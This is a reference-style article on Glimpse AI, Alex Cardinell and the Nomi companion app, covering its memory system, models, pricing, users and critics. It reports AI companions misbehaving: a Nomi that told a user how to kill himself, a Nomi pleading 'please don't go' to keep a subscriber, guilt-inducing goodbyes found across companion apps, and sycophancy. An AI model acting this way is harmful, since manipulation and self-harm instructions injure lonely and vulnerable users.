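# Glimpse AI, its founder Alex Cardinell, and the Nomi companion app

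## Alex Cardinell and the founding of Glimpse AI, to 2023

Nomi is an app for adults in which people create artificial characters and talk with them by text or voice. Glimpse AI, a small Baltimore company that Alex Cardinell founded and still runs, released it in 2023. The company also calls each character a Nomi. Users choose a character's gender, name and face, and can add a personality and an invented past. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, quotes the company's sales pitch as "An AI companion with memory and a soul." The company offers Nomi as a mentor, girlfriend or boyfriend on Apple's App Store, where the app is rated 18+.

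### Companions and language models

An AI companion is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. People treated chatbots as companions long before the present technology. In *Meet Kevin's A.I. Friends* (2024), an episode of The New York Times podcast Hard Fork, hosts Kevin Roose and Casey Newton remembered SmarterChild, a program on AOL Instant Messenger in the early 2000s. One of them had talked to it for hours, though it could do little more than report the weather.

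The change came from large language models, programs that learn from a great deal of text how to continue a conversation one word-piece at a time. The model uses the text so far to work out which pieces are likely to come next, adds one of them and repeats the process. A companion app puts a description of a character before the conversation, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. Voice calls also used a language model when Roose tried six of these apps, including Nomi, in the spring of 2024. As he understood it, the software turned his speech into text, passed the text to the model and read the reply aloud, so the model never received his tone of voice.

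This matters for claims about what a Nomi knows or feels. The character exists as text, and the model produces whatever suits the text. One of Roose's companions, made with the rival app Kindroid, talked about a camping trip to Yosemite that never happened. A Digital Trends reviewer had a Nomi that often forgot her gender.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples to change how it behaves. A company that wants a warm talker collects conversations in which the replies are warm and stay in character, and trains the model on them until it answers the same way. Two companies can fine-tune the same model to behave in opposite ways. Roose told listeners of The New York Times podcast that the big general chatbots kept reminding him they were language models without feelings, and a companion company wants those reminders gone. According to TechCrunch's *Nomi's companion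 chatbots will now remember things*, Glimpse AI built its model in-house and trains it for companionship. "In-house" could mean that the company trained the model from scratch or that it fine-tuned one from elsewhere, which costs vastly less.

### The market Nomi entered

Replika, which CNBC's *What am I falling in love with?* (2025) dates to 2017, is built around a single personal companion who grows familiar over months of conversation. Character.AI, which CNBC dates to 2021, instead offers a large stock of characters that users can browse and talk to. *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion* (Metz, 2023) introduced it to business readers as a place to talk to Albert Einstein, Elon Musk or Mickey Mouse. By May 2024 the company claimed 3.5 million daily users. It is now bankrupt, as *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026)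 reported in October 2026.

Nomi combined features from each. Users make and keep their own characters, as on Replika, but they can have several and put them together in a group chat.

Roose had expected realistic AI friends to follow the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but he found that the companies with the strongest models did not want to make them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, more or less said so on The New York Times podcast in 2023. That left AI companions to smaller firms, and users were vulnerable to those firms' decisions.

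Replika's developers had marketed the app as the "AI companion who cares", and it offered sexting and other erotic roleplay. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. The developers then removed the erotic roleplay. Fortune (2023) reported that some users described grief, loss and heartbreak, much as people do after a breakup with a human partner.

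Users' strong reaction to the dropped feature is easier to understand from the way the product works. A Replika user had one companion, perhaps after years of conversation, and the maker could change its behaviour overnight while keeping its name and face the same. As TechCrunch pointed out, many of these users had no other romantic or sexual outlet, so a refusal from the companion felt like the ultimate rejection.

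Fortune presented the change as a result of the Italian order, whereas TechCrunch wrote only that it was "possibly" due to pressure from the Italian regulators. TechCrunch's wording seems better. The timing suggests a link, but the order concerned only the data of users in Italy, and a company can stop processing that data without ending erotic talk for everyone else. The developers may have feared further orders or had reasons of their own.

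Cardinell took the opposite approach with Nomi and has defended it in public. He told TechCrunch that users need to trust that the developers will not radically change things because an investor got scared. Asked on a New York Times podcast why Nomi allows erotic roleplay when many competitors forbid it, he said it was not the company's place to tell people how to interact with an entity they feel very close to. He thought a sudden corporate refusal in the middle of a conversation would spoil what a companion is good for. He gave the example of a user who had told nobody about their childhood abuse until they told their Nomi.

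This is a somewhat persuasive argument against interrupting people, and the Replika episode supports it. But the example does not quite fit the question. A user who discloses past abuse needs a companion that will keep discussing a painful subject, and a company could allow that while still forbidding erotic roleplay. Cardinell's case for permitting both depends on his more general view that any censorship gets in the way.

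Cardinell told CNBC that he had wanted to launch a companion app as early as 2018, when the technology was not quite ready, which suggests that Nomi was not simply a response to Replika's change. By 2018 he had been in the business of machine-written text for some years.

### Cardinell's earlier companies

Cardinell grew up in Bel Air and then Towson, both suburbs of Baltimore. He told CNBC that he spent his summer break at age twelve developing technology; The Banner mentions websites and computer games. In middle school he became absorbed in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which computer scientist Ray Kurzweil predicts that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence and merge with it by the middle of this century. He graduated from the Friends School of Baltimore in 2010, studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and dropped out to found technology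 companies.

The trade press for website owners names the companies that the Banner does not. Niche Pursuits' *Article Forge vs WordAi*, a review on a site that earns commission from its links, identifies Cardinell as the founder of Article Forge and the founder and CEO of Glimpse.ai. It says his company Cortx owns both Article Forge and WordAi. SourceForge's *Article Forge*, a software directory page, gives 2014 as the year Cortx began.

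Both products serve people who want their websites to rank well in Google. Article Forge takes a keyword and writes an article about it. WordAi takes an existing text and rewrites it sentence by sentence until it passes as a new one, which the industry calls spinning. The two connect, so a customer can order one article and have WordAi produce up to ten versions of it.

Cardinell explained how Article Forge worked to Vator (2022), a technology news site, in October 2022, less than a year before Nomi appeared. He was then its CEO and led the research of seven machine learning engineers. Several models first planned the article so that a text of 1,500 words or more would stick to one point. The model that wrote it repeatedly queried an internal search engine, which held curated facts in three-part form, such as "Article Forge, founder, Alex Cardinell". Another model graded the quality of text,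 and the company made sure that its content passed. Cardinell said that nearly every competing tool relied on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, and that their makers could only hope OpenAI would release something better. He preferred to have his own models, which his team could improve.

Much of this looks like preparation for Nomi. A team that trains its own language model and has it retrieve stored facts as it writes already has most of the parts of a companion app, where the facts are about the user instead of the world. This resemblance does not show that Nomi reused any code or model from the earlier product.

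Cardinell's forecasts warrant some caution. In the same interview, he told Vator that an update due within weeks would bring the articles to human-level quality with no editing needed. The Niche Pursuits reviewer tried the fourth version of Article Forge and found the results highly inconsistent. An article it generated about Article Forge itself switched halfway through to describing Jasper, a competitor. The reviewer may have used an older version than the one Cardinell had in mind, so the review doesn't conclusively disprove his forecast. The company has since used "human-level" for his next product, promising on the App Store that Nomi is the only AI with "human-level long term memory".

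Cardinell says suicides in his extended family led him to think about how AI could help with mental health and loneliness.

### The money, the names and the launch date

Glimpse AI has no outside investors. Its starting capital "came from a past exit", according to TechCrunch, and the rest of its funding comes from users who pay for premium features. An exit is the sale of a company, or of a founder's stake in one. TechCrunch does not name the company Cardinell sold or give the price.

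There is little evidence that the company Cardinell sold was Article Forge or WordAi, the obvious candidates. In October 2022 he still introduced himself to Vator as the founder and CEO of Article Forge. Niche Pursuits describes Cortx, which owns both tools, as his company in the same passage that gives him the Glimpse.ai title. If he did sell one of the two, he either sold it in the short time between the Vator interview and the launch of Nomi or stayed in charge after the sale. He may equally well have sold another company earlier.

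Glimpse is the company behind the Nomi brand, but sources name it in different ways. Apple's App Store lists AI GLIMPSE INC as the app's seller and Nomi.ai as its developer, while regulators' papers use the name Glimpse.AI, Inc. Journalists mostly call the company Nomi or Nomi AI, after the product. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the app as Nomi.AI.

Officials have not always kept to this. In December 2025 the attorneys general of a group of US states and territories wrote to thirteen recipients about harmful chatbot output, addressing one copy to "Nomi AI" at 901 South Bond Street #204, Baltimore (Attorneys General, 2025). They also listed Luka and Replika as separate recipients, although Luka makes Replika, so the letter is better evidence of Glimpse AI's mailing address than of its legal name. The address is a waterfront building in the Fells Point neighbourhood. Reporters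 from The Banner who went there found the office empty and unlit, with no sign. The company's handful of employees often work remotely.

The Banner and CNBC both date the founding of Glimpse AI to 2023 without giving a day. An online directory of AI tools dates the app's launch to 20 May 2023, while MWM's *Nomi*, a page of app-store data, gives 5 July 2023 as the first release of the iPhone version. Both dates could be right if a web version opened in May and the iPhone app followed in July, but that is a guess. Roose's remark on The New York Times podcast of 10 May 2024 that Nomi had been around for about a year fits either date. The July date is better supported but applies only to the iPhone app. Without a dated announcement from Glimpse AI, the safest statement is that Nomi was open to the public by 5 July 2023, about five months after the Italian order against Replika.

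## How Nomi's memory and characters work

### Making a Nomi

A new user gives a name, age and gender and then creates a character. According to eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, an entry in the Australian regulator's guide to popular apps, the user picks the Nomi's gender, name and type of relationship, which can be friendship, romantic, mentor or custom. The user also picks key traits, such as affectionate, confident, flirty or shy. These traits are fixed once the Nomi is created, although the user can build on them over time. Finally, the user adds a backstory and chooses a face from a gallery of AI-generated portraits in a realistic or anime style.

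Users customise a Nomi largely by typing. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin tested five companion apps in November 2025, and *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) describes customising a Nomi as a series of free-text boxes. A reviewer, in Digital Trends' *Nomi is one of the most unsettling (and amazing) apps*, modelled a Nomi on a friend who had died of cancer, and had to put the friend's hobbies, passions and weaknesses into words. Users cannot upload their own images as a Nomi's likeness, as Glimpse AI told the regulator for eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

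Like companion apps generally, Nomi can include text the user has typed in what the model receives before each reply. Glimpse AI told eSafety that some time after September 2025 it added a hidden, always-present safety instruction to the "Boundaries" section of every Nomi, so the model receives at least that section as an instruction whenever it writes.

For voice chat, users can make a custom voice or choose one from the library of the speech-synthesis company ElevenLabs. They can also send photos. When the Digital Trends reviewer sent pictures of a beach and a laptop, his Nomi described them well, and it corrected him when he deliberately mislabelled a picture. On Nomi's App Store page, the company also lists, without dates, web links, group chats, and "Shared Notes" in which a user can add to a character's identity or a roleplay. By November 2025, Rauh and colleagues had also found video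 generation and voice calls, but none of the games, levels or shops that some of Nomi's rivals have.

Some features suggest that a Nomi has a life outside the chat. A Nomi can send "selfies", which an image generator makes on request. The company describes them as photos of what the Nomi is wearing and doing in real time. Users can also turn on proactive messages, in which a Nomi writes first. eSafety gives the example of a Nomi that "carries out an activity" while the user is away and then sends a message about it. A timer can prompt the model to write such a message, just as a user's text would, and the model can make up the activity.

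### Why a language model forgets

Training sets the numbers inside a language model, and talking to the model does not change them. The same model serves many users, so any information it uses about one of them has to be in the text that the app sends for that reply. The amount of text the model can process at once is limited, and this limit is called the context window.

Suppose a window holds 8,000 word pieces, the character's description takes up 1,000 of them, and a message averages 50. The app can then send the last 140 messages. If a user and a Nomi exchange 70 messages a day, Monday's conversation drops out during Wednesday. If the user mentioned a sister's illness on Monday, by Thursday the text sent to the model no longer includes it, and the Nomi may send a cheerful question about the family. Windows have grown a great deal since 2023, which delays the problem, but longer text takes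 more computation to process, and years of daily talk will outgrow most windows.

The usual remedy is to keep memories outside the model and put a few of them back when they are relevant. The software first turns older conversation into short notes, for example "finds Dana in accounts hard to work with". It then converts each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that notes with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new message arrives, the software converts that too and compares it with the stored notes. A common measure is cosine similarity:

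sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the list of numbers for the new message and m is the list for a stored note. The result is close to 1 when the two lists point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The software selects the notes with the highest scores, often giving extra weight to recent ones, and places them before the conversation. The model then continues this combined text, which mentions Dana.

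A system can fail to store a fact, or store it and still not use it. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023), a study of Replika users, describes a user who went through the items in their Replika's "memory bank", a store of conversation summaries, and asked about them one by one. The Replika could not retrieve them. Other users had to remind their companions of their hobbies or even their names.

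### The introspection step

Matching by meaning also misses connections that a friend would make. A friend who heard "I had a rough day at work" would wonder about Dana first, but the message may score higher against a note about the user's new office than against the note about Dana, because it doesn't mention a colleague.

Cardinell told TechCrunch in September 2024 how Nomi handles this problem. OpenAI had just announced o1, a model that reasons in steps before it answers. He said Nomi applied the same principles to memory and emotional intelligence, and called the result "chain of introspection, or chain of memory". Before a Nomi replies, an explicit introspection step selects the relevant parts of its past with the user. He compared this to human working memory, since people do not consider everything they remember at once either.

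In the article's example, a user tells their Nomi about a bad day at work. The Nomi recalls that the user does not get on with a certain teammate and asks whether that is the reason. It can then remind the user how they have handled conflicts before, and give more practical advice than a stranger could.

This takes two memories. The first, about the teammate, helps the model guess at something the user has not said. The second, about past conflicts, is useful only if that guess is right. A system that searched once for notes resembling "rough day" could easily miss both, but a model that first writes out possible reasons for the bad day can search more effectively. If the guess is wrong and the user had made an expensive mistake, a question about the teammate invites them to blame someone else, and an agreeable companion may go along with it.

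Cardinell has disclosed the step and its purpose, but he has not explained how the software stores and ranks memories, or whether the model that writes the reply also selects them. He told Digital Trends that much of Nomi's "secret sauce" had to remain secret. The account of notes and embeddings above therefore describes how such systems commonly work, and Nomi's may differ.

### The Mind Map

The company later let users see part of the memory through the Mind Map. Nerdbot's *The Birth of Deep AI Continuity*, a contributed and very enthusiastic review from November 2025, describes the Mind Map as a layer above the core memory that uses long-term memories to create linked entries for people, places, things, concepts and goals. In an example from the company's release post, repeated in the review, a user talks about a grandfather's career at NASA in one chat and about an interest in engineering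 months later, and the Mind Map connects the two.

Entries start to appear after about 500 messages. Users can view them as a network of bubbles or as a table, and can correct them or add their own. The reviewer, who had not been using Nomi for long, typed in entries to start the map. This shows that the display works, but does not test whether the software can build a good map from conversation.

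Being able to edit the entries is an advantage because a connection is an interpretation. Nomi might link the grandfather and the engineering as "wants to follow in his grandfather's footsteps", which the user never said and may resent. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compares companion and assistant systems, says the important differences between them are whose statements and interpretations become records and how those records get corrected or removed. Users often cannot see this happen, but the Mind Map shows them some of it. Since the map sits above the core memory, though, correcting an entry may not change the memories it came from.

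### Evidence on how well it works

Glimpse AI calls Nomi the only AI with "human-level long term memory" on its App Store page. There seems to be no published independent test of this claim. The Trinity College Dublin study comes closest, but Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions were too short to explore memory. They counted advertising claims about the characters' capabilities in Linky, Nomi and Replika as misleading, and gave "infinite" memory as an example without specifying which of the three had promised it.

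Cardinell's claim that "Nomis remember everything" is easier to defend if he meant that the app stores every message, which costs little. Users care whether a Nomi recalls the right one, and he told TechCrunch that choosing which memories to use is a big part of the work.

"Only" is also doubtful. By May 2024 other companions with long-term memory existed, among them the research chatbot SiliconFriend and the commercial service Personal.ai, both of which appear in *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (2024). The company has not defined "human-level", though it could reply that the other companions' memory falls short of it. Taken literally, the term is a strange thing to promise, because people forget most of what they hear and misremember some of the rest.

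The other evidence is users' accounts, many of which are favourable. In Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming*, a woman with 23 Nomis says they remember what people tell them and relate to it. One App Store reviewer wrote that Nomis can remember things from months ago. Satisfied users are more likely to stay for months and write such reviews, and few will have counted how often their Nomi forgot something.

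The Digital Trends review, in which a Nomi kept forgetting her gender, is contrary evidence, but the memory system may not be at fault. Gender is one of the first things a user sets, and a sensible design would always include it in the model's input. If Nomi does this, the model failed to use information it already had, and better retrieval would not have helped.

In a fair test, the user would mention some facts, chat about other things for weeks, and then check whether Nomi remembers them. The test would also need to check whether Nomi brings the facts up without being asked, since the bad-day example depends on that. *MemUse* (2026) similarly proposes moving from direct questions to testing how naturally a system brings memories into a long conversation.

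### What "in-house" means

Cardinell told Digital Trends that Nomi ran on "an in-house model that we have trained on our own data", and TechCrunch also reported that the company had built its model in-house. Axios, in 2024, described an in-house language model "based on different open source models". Open source here loosely means that a model's makers have published it for others to download and alter. In a more detailed answer covering July to September 2025, Glimpse AI told eSafety, the Australian regulator, that it does no pretraining, meaning it does not train a model from scratch.

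These statements are consistent. Glimpse AI most likely fine-tunes a model that someone else pretrained and published, adapting it for companionship, and calls the result its own. eSafety defines a proprietary model as one that a company develops and trains for exclusive use in its products, which could include a fine-tuned model. At least for 2025, "in-house" means fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch, as one would expect of a company that reported seven staff.

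The company uses other models too. It reported the following mix to eSafety, which did not verify any company's answers:

| Type of model | Share of Nomi's models | Number, if there are six |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | about 17% | 1 |
| Commercial baseline (released by another company, unmodified) | about 67% | 4 |
| Community fine-tuned (altered and shared by outside developers) | about 17% | 1 |

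The last column is an inference. Six is the smallest number that gives these shares, though twelve would too. Six seems more likely because eSafety refers to "its proprietary model" in the singular.

The company's own model makes up only a sixth of the models behind Nomi, but it may write much more than a sixth of the messages, since one model may handle nearly all the conversation while another makes the occasional video. The company told eSafety that it trains no models on images, so its image and video generators presumably come from elsewhere and account for much of the other five-sixths. The proprietary model is then probably the one that writes the messages. This is a deduction, because eSafety asked for the names of the models but published none.

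Fine-tuning a published model gives Glimpse AI some of the independence that Cardinell wanted at Article Forge, where he disliked relying on OpenAI's next release. A company with its own copy of a model can keep running it after the original maker moves on to a newer one. But the company doesn't control the pretraining, and eSafety notes that companies using outside models may not know what data they were trained on.

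### Training on conversations

Glimpse AI also told eSafety that it used individual and collective user histories to improve replies and fine-tune its models. The "own data" that Cardinell mentioned may therefore include what users have written to their Nomis. The company described a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of replies to train the model to produce the kind they prefer. It said it ran a classifier during this stage to detect child sexual abuse and self-harm material.

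Fine-tuning is harder to undo than a stored memory, which is text that the company can in principle find and delete. Fine-tuning spreads the influence of many conversations across the numbers in a model that other people also use, so nobody can easily remove one person's share. The word "individual" need not mean that each user gets a separately trained model. eSafety's question covered both improving replies and training future models, and looking up a user's old messages would count as improving replies.

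Hong Shen, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in Axios that people might not realise companion apps could train on their sensitive data. Rauh and colleagues found that Nomi's terms allowed the company to use data for "any purpose", which they consider contrary to the European rule that companies must collect personal data for specified purposes.

### The "memory and a soul" slogan

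Glimpse AI has built the memory its slogan refers to, but "soul" is harder to define. The company uses the word heavily, and the app's full title on Google Play has been "Nomi: AI Companion with a Soul". In ordinary use, the word implies someone who still exists between conversations and to whom things matter.

The company does not appear to have explained what it means by a soul. The closest thing to an explanation is the sales text after the slogan in Indexator's directory entry *nomi ai*, which promises that "humanlike memory and creativity" will foster a deep, consistent and evolving relationship. Read that way, a soul is little more than a character that stays recognisable. A French description in the same entry makes a bolder claim, offering a companion with memory and *émotions*.

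The description, the stored memories and the fine-tuned model together can give a Nomi an at least partly stable character, one that sounds much the same from week to week. But this continuity depends on stored text and on a model that the company can replace. The TechCrunch reporter found little depth in her Nomi, Vanessa, when she asked Vanessa about herself. Vanessa always answered that things were fine, and when asked whether anything was bothering her, she changed the subject back to the reporter.

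Yet the app can produce strongly emotional messages when a user is about to leave. When Rauh and colleagues told a Nomi they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". This was a single message, and the researchers found more humanlike design overall in Paradot and Replika. It still shows why the slogan matters, because a user who believes a Nomi has a soul has a reason to feel guilty about cancelling a subscription.

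The sharpest criticism came after the company used similar language to defend itself. A February 2025 MIT Technology Review story about a Nomi that had told a user how to kill himself quoted the company as not wanting to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". In *Company creates AI chatbot that encourages suicide*, an editor's note introducing a repost of the story, ISPR criticized the company for first marketing its product as a sentient social being and then defending it as one. Jonathan May, a principal researcher at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, also commented on the story, according to USC Viterbi's *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (2025).

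The complaint is a good one whether or not a machine could ever have thoughts. Censorship means stopping someone from saying what they would otherwise say. Glimpse AI chose the model, fine-tuned it to be a companion and gives it hidden instructions, so there is no earlier, freer Nomi whose views a filter would suppress. Cardinell's argument for allowing erotic roleplay, which he compared to staying out of people's bedrooms in Digital Trends, is better because it is about the user's freedom and doesn't require the Nomi to have a soul.

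## Subscriptions, users and rivals, 2024 to 2026

### What Nomi costs

Anyone can talk to a Nomi for free, up to a limit on messages. A paid plan lifts the limit and adds more characters and features. AI Directory, a third-party catalogue of AI tools, lists these plans:

| Plan | Price | Cost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $15.99 a month | $191.88 |
| Quarterly | $39.99 every three months | $159.96 |
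| Launch plan | $9.99 a month | $119.88 |
| Yearly | $99.99 a year | $99.99 |

The launch plan seems to have been an early offer that new customers may no longer get. The yearly price matches the $99 that The Banner reported, and a reviewer on Nomi's British App Store page calculated that hers came to just over £8 a month. By the seventh month, monthly payments add up to more than the yearly price, so the yearly plan suits anyone who expects to stay that long. One reviewer on the US App Store bought a monthly subscription within an hour of downloading the app and a yearly one within a day.

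Reviewers say subscribers get ten Nomis instead of one, unlimited messages and a daily allowance of pictures, which one reviewer put at 20 and another at 40. Credit packs cost $4.99 to $99.99 and pay for extras such as more pictures. A British user complained that she needed a second subscription, to ElevenLabs, to get the voices she wanted.

A user of the free version complained in a review that the message limit can interrupt a "juicy conversation" and that the break leaves time to think. Users are most likely to pay when the limit interrupts them like this.

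### A company without investors

Cardinell's remark about scared investors amounts to a business argument for self-funding. Investors hope to sell their stakes at a profit, so if a scandal threatens the sale, they may push a founder to remove whatever caused it. Without investors, Cardinell can promise not to alter users' companions.

This is right about investors, but sudden changes can have other causes. Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023 after a regulator's order. App stores can also set conditions, and Cardinell can change his mind or sell the company, as he sold an earlier one. Investors would at least have a say in either decision. Glimpse AI has already added the hidden safety instruction to every Nomi at once, some time after September 2025, without needing users' agreement. That change was modest and probably good.

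Self-funding also leaves the company dependent on renewals. Glimpse AI loses revenue if a subscriber finds a partner, or feels less lonely, and cancels. Subscribers pay the same for ten messages a day as for a thousand, and each message adds to the company's computing costs. The most profitable customer would therefore renew every year and hardly write, though people who hardly write probably don't renew. Amy Marsh, a sexologist and early tester of Nomi, told Digital Trends that a chatbot's fundamental purpose is to keep the conversation going, which is slightly off for Nomi's paying users.

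The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found the same incentive in much smaller businesses. Noé Campo, who runs the companion site Seewa AI alone in Paris, allows ten free messages a day. He told the reporters that the aim is to restrict free use as much as possible. When a user has been silent for several days, his software sends an email along the lines of "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Nomi's proactive messages could have a similar effect, although users have to turn them on.

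Julian De Freitas, a professor at Harvard Business School, analysed 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps and found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of the replies, the Bureau reports. Some companions made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some wrote as if the user could not leave. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The Bureau names four of the six apps, and Nomi is not one of them, so the percentage may not hold for Nomi. The Trinity College Dublin researchers received one such reply from a Nomi, "please don't go", but did not report how often Nomis send them.

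### How many people use it

Glimpse AI says more than a million people have tried a Nomi relationship. In February 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that, according to a market intelligence firm, Nomi had 120,000 downloads and Character.AI had 51 million, 425 times as many. Glimpse AI's figure is more than eight times the firm's download count for Nomi.

Both numbers for Nomi could be right. The firm counted downloads, and people can also use Nomi through its website without downloading anything. The million is probably also the later figure, and cumulative totals never fall. The company has not defined "tried". If it means accounts, some people will be counted more than once. Cardinell pointed out in The Daily Dot's *‘I don’t want fights’* that users don't have to sign up with their personal email address, which makes it easy to open several accounts. Outside firms generally estimate downloads,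 and their estimates for small apps can be rough.

Neither figure shows how many people use Nomi now or how many pay for it. MIT Technology Review also reported that users spend an average of 41 minutes a day chatting with their Nomis. It did not explain who measured this or whether the average includes people who signed up and never came back. A few heavy users can also raise an average a lot. Minh Luong, who built the companion platform OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that its average user spent about 30 minutes a day there, while the top 1% spent three to four hours.

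The staff figure is more certain. Glimpse AI told eSafety that it had seven staff on 30 September 2025, and The Banner also counted seven full-time employees. Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety alone. Glimpse AI is small, so it does not need many customers. For example, ten thousand yearly subscribers would bring in about $1 million before app store commissions, though the company has not published its actual number of subscribers.

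Cardinell has unusually close contact with his users. He said he had spoken with more than 10,000 of them, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). That averages nine or ten a day since the launch, which is believable if he counts short exchanges on Reddit and Discord, where he spends a good part of his day.

### The people who talk to Nomis

Nikolai Daskalov, a man in his sixties in Virginia, told CNBC that he found companionship with a Nomi called Leah after his wife died. He does not want to date another human and wants to hold on to the memory of his wife.

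The Banner interviewed a university administrator in central Illinois who has been married for 21 years and has two teenage children and about 25 Nomis. His friends drifted away to raise families, and his Nomis will discuss economic theory, which bores everyone else. One of them, Sophie, is his girlfriend. In their roleplay he is a widower raising the children alone, which he admits is dark but prefers to acting out an affair. He calls the roleplay a kind of marriage practice because he can try saying things that feel awkward. His wife agrees that the marriage is strong but is "reluctant to give Nomi credit for that".

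Lee Stranahan, a 59-year-old political writer and radio host, had several strokes that damaged his sight and speech and made dating harder. He built a Nomi called Cait. After a bitter divorce, he told The Daily Dot that he did not want a partner who disagrees with him. He hopes Cait will one day have a robot body and look after him in old age.

Daskalov and Stranahan use a Nomi in place of a human partner. The administrator and the woman with 23 Nomis who spoke to Axios under the name Rainy have added theirs to full households. Rainy still goes out with friends and says she just watches less television.

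These accounts are useful, but they come from people who were happy to talk. A company official introduced The Banner to the administrator, and Stranahan eagerly promotes Cait. Reporters are much less likely to meet someone who got bored after a week, or whose marriage suffered. A local matchmaker, Susan Trombetti, did tell The Banner about a woman who had approved of her partner's AI girlfriend but later saw it as emotional cheating. Trombetti did not say which app he used.

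### What researchers make of it

No published study seems to have examined Nomi users as a group. The nearest evidence is a US and UK survey on AI companionship in general by Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. Axios reports that nearly 80% of respondents aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship, but that fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with one, and no other age group had a higher rate. If these figures are right, people like Daskalov are a small minority of those who try AI companionship, though they may well be a larger share of Nomi's paying users.

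A Stanford study of adults with autism gives some support to the administrator's idea of practice. Participants practised conversations with a chatbot called Noora and developed empathy skills that carried over to interactions with real people. But Noora's makers designed it for practice. A Nomi is a companion that users pay for and enjoy, and it may teach them that awkward remarks will always be well received.

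Jessica Stansbury, a psychologist who directs the University of Baltimore's artificial intelligence center, worries that users will come to expect too much of people, because no human can be as patient and attentive as a Nomi. She tried Nomi for The Banner and recruited her husband to try it too. His Nomi soon sent him a picture of herself in her underwear, and he panicked and deleted the chat. The psychotherapist Lori Gottlieb, speaking to Michigan Public (2025) about companion apps generally, described the user and the AI as alone together in "a bubble of validation" that will eventually feel empty.

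Jaime Banks, who studies human-AI interaction at Syracuse University, is more sympathetic. She told The Banner that the vast majority of users are not delusional and know what they are doing, and that people who have been treated badly by other people have good reason to look elsewhere. She answers the charge that users are confused, but not Stansbury's worry, because someone who knows that a Nomi is software can still lose patience with a husband who forgets things.

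Liesel Sharabi of Arizona State University offers a more useful test. She told The Daily Dot that an AI companion is less dangerous as one part of a varied social life, and can be very harmful when it replaces human contact altogether. By that test, Rainy and the administrator look fairly safe. Stranahan's case is harder to judge because it depends on whether he would otherwise have found a human partner or been alone. Sharabi also expects these apps to appeal most to people who already struggle to connect, who are the most likely to replace people with an app.

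Cardinell accepts part of the criticism. He told Axios that sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever a user says, is the hardest problem in companion AI because models have no "internal concept of truth". But he also told The Daily Dot that he had spoken to people who began seeing a mental health professional because their Nomi urged them to. A more argumentative Nomi might be better for many users, but Stranahan chose his because he was tired of arguments, and he could cancel his subscription if it argued with him.

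### Nomi beside Replika and Character.AI

| | Nomi | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Several private companions, made by the user | One long-term companion | A large stock of characters to browse and talk to |
| Size | Over 1 million have tried it (company figure); 120,000 downloads by early 2025 | Tens of millions of users (company figure) | 51 million downloads by early 2025 |
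| Funding | No outside investors | Venture capital | Venture capital; once valued at over $1 billion |
| Sexual content | Allowed in conversation | Erotic roleplay removed in 2023, with adjustments since | Filtered, more strictly for minors |
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 | Formerly open to teenagers; later closed open-ended chat to under-18s |

Among its rivals, Nomi is closest in purpose to Replika, while Character.AI differs from it most in size. Nomi is more permissive with text than with images. A subscriber of almost a year wrote on the App Store that the image generator refuses explicit requests, and recommended a competitor, Candy, to people who mainly want explicit images.

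The history of Character.AI complicates Cardinell's argument about investors. The company did abruptly cut off open-ended chat for minors, but it did so after families sued, blaming the app for serious harm to their children, including suicides. Axios reports that the company settled several of these suits in January 2026. A self-funded company facing the same suits would have had much the same reasons to act and less money to defend itself.

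Many of the teenagers then looked for other apps. The Bureau found Reddit threads full of them asking for alternatives, and developers of small sites who set out to recruit them. It does not accuse Nomi of recruiting teenagers. But Nomi is known for unfiltered conversation, which makes it an obvious place for them to look, so it matters how well Glimpse AI enforces its minimum age.

### The adults-only rule

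eSafety explains in its guide to Nomi that users state their own age when they open an account. A fifteen-year-old can therefore enter a false one. Glimpse AI told eSafety that it permanently bans or suspends an account when it finds that the user is under 18.

The App Store rating added little protection because, during the period eSafety examined (July to September 2025), Apple checked ages only where a parent had switched on parental controls. Nomi was rated 17+ on an older version of its page and is now rated 18+, probably because Apple changed its age categories. The regulator concluded that none of the four services it questioned (Nomi, Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI) had a robust way to check or estimate users' ages.

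Some children still used Nomi. In a 2026 eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 0.3%, or about six children, had used it at some time, compared with 5% for Character.AI. That would be about 7,500 of the 2.5 million Australians of that age, but with so few positive answers the true number could easily be anywhere from 3,000 to 17,000. The 0.3% includes every child who had ever used Nomi, whether once or every night.

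Character.AI uses a stronger check. Its system first estimates from account data whether a user is an adult, and a user it wrongly flags as a minor can send a selfie, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025). Collecting selfies would conflict with Nomi's approach to privacy, since Cardinell told The Daily Dot that the company wants "as little info about you as possible". One user wrote that he would be mortified if another human ever saw his erotic roleplay, and people like him may not want to send a selfie to the same company. An outside firm could reduce this problem by doing the check and passing on only a yes or no. Nomi also has a commercial reason to avoid stronger age verification, which Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a rival roleplay app in Romania, told the Bureau would drive users away.

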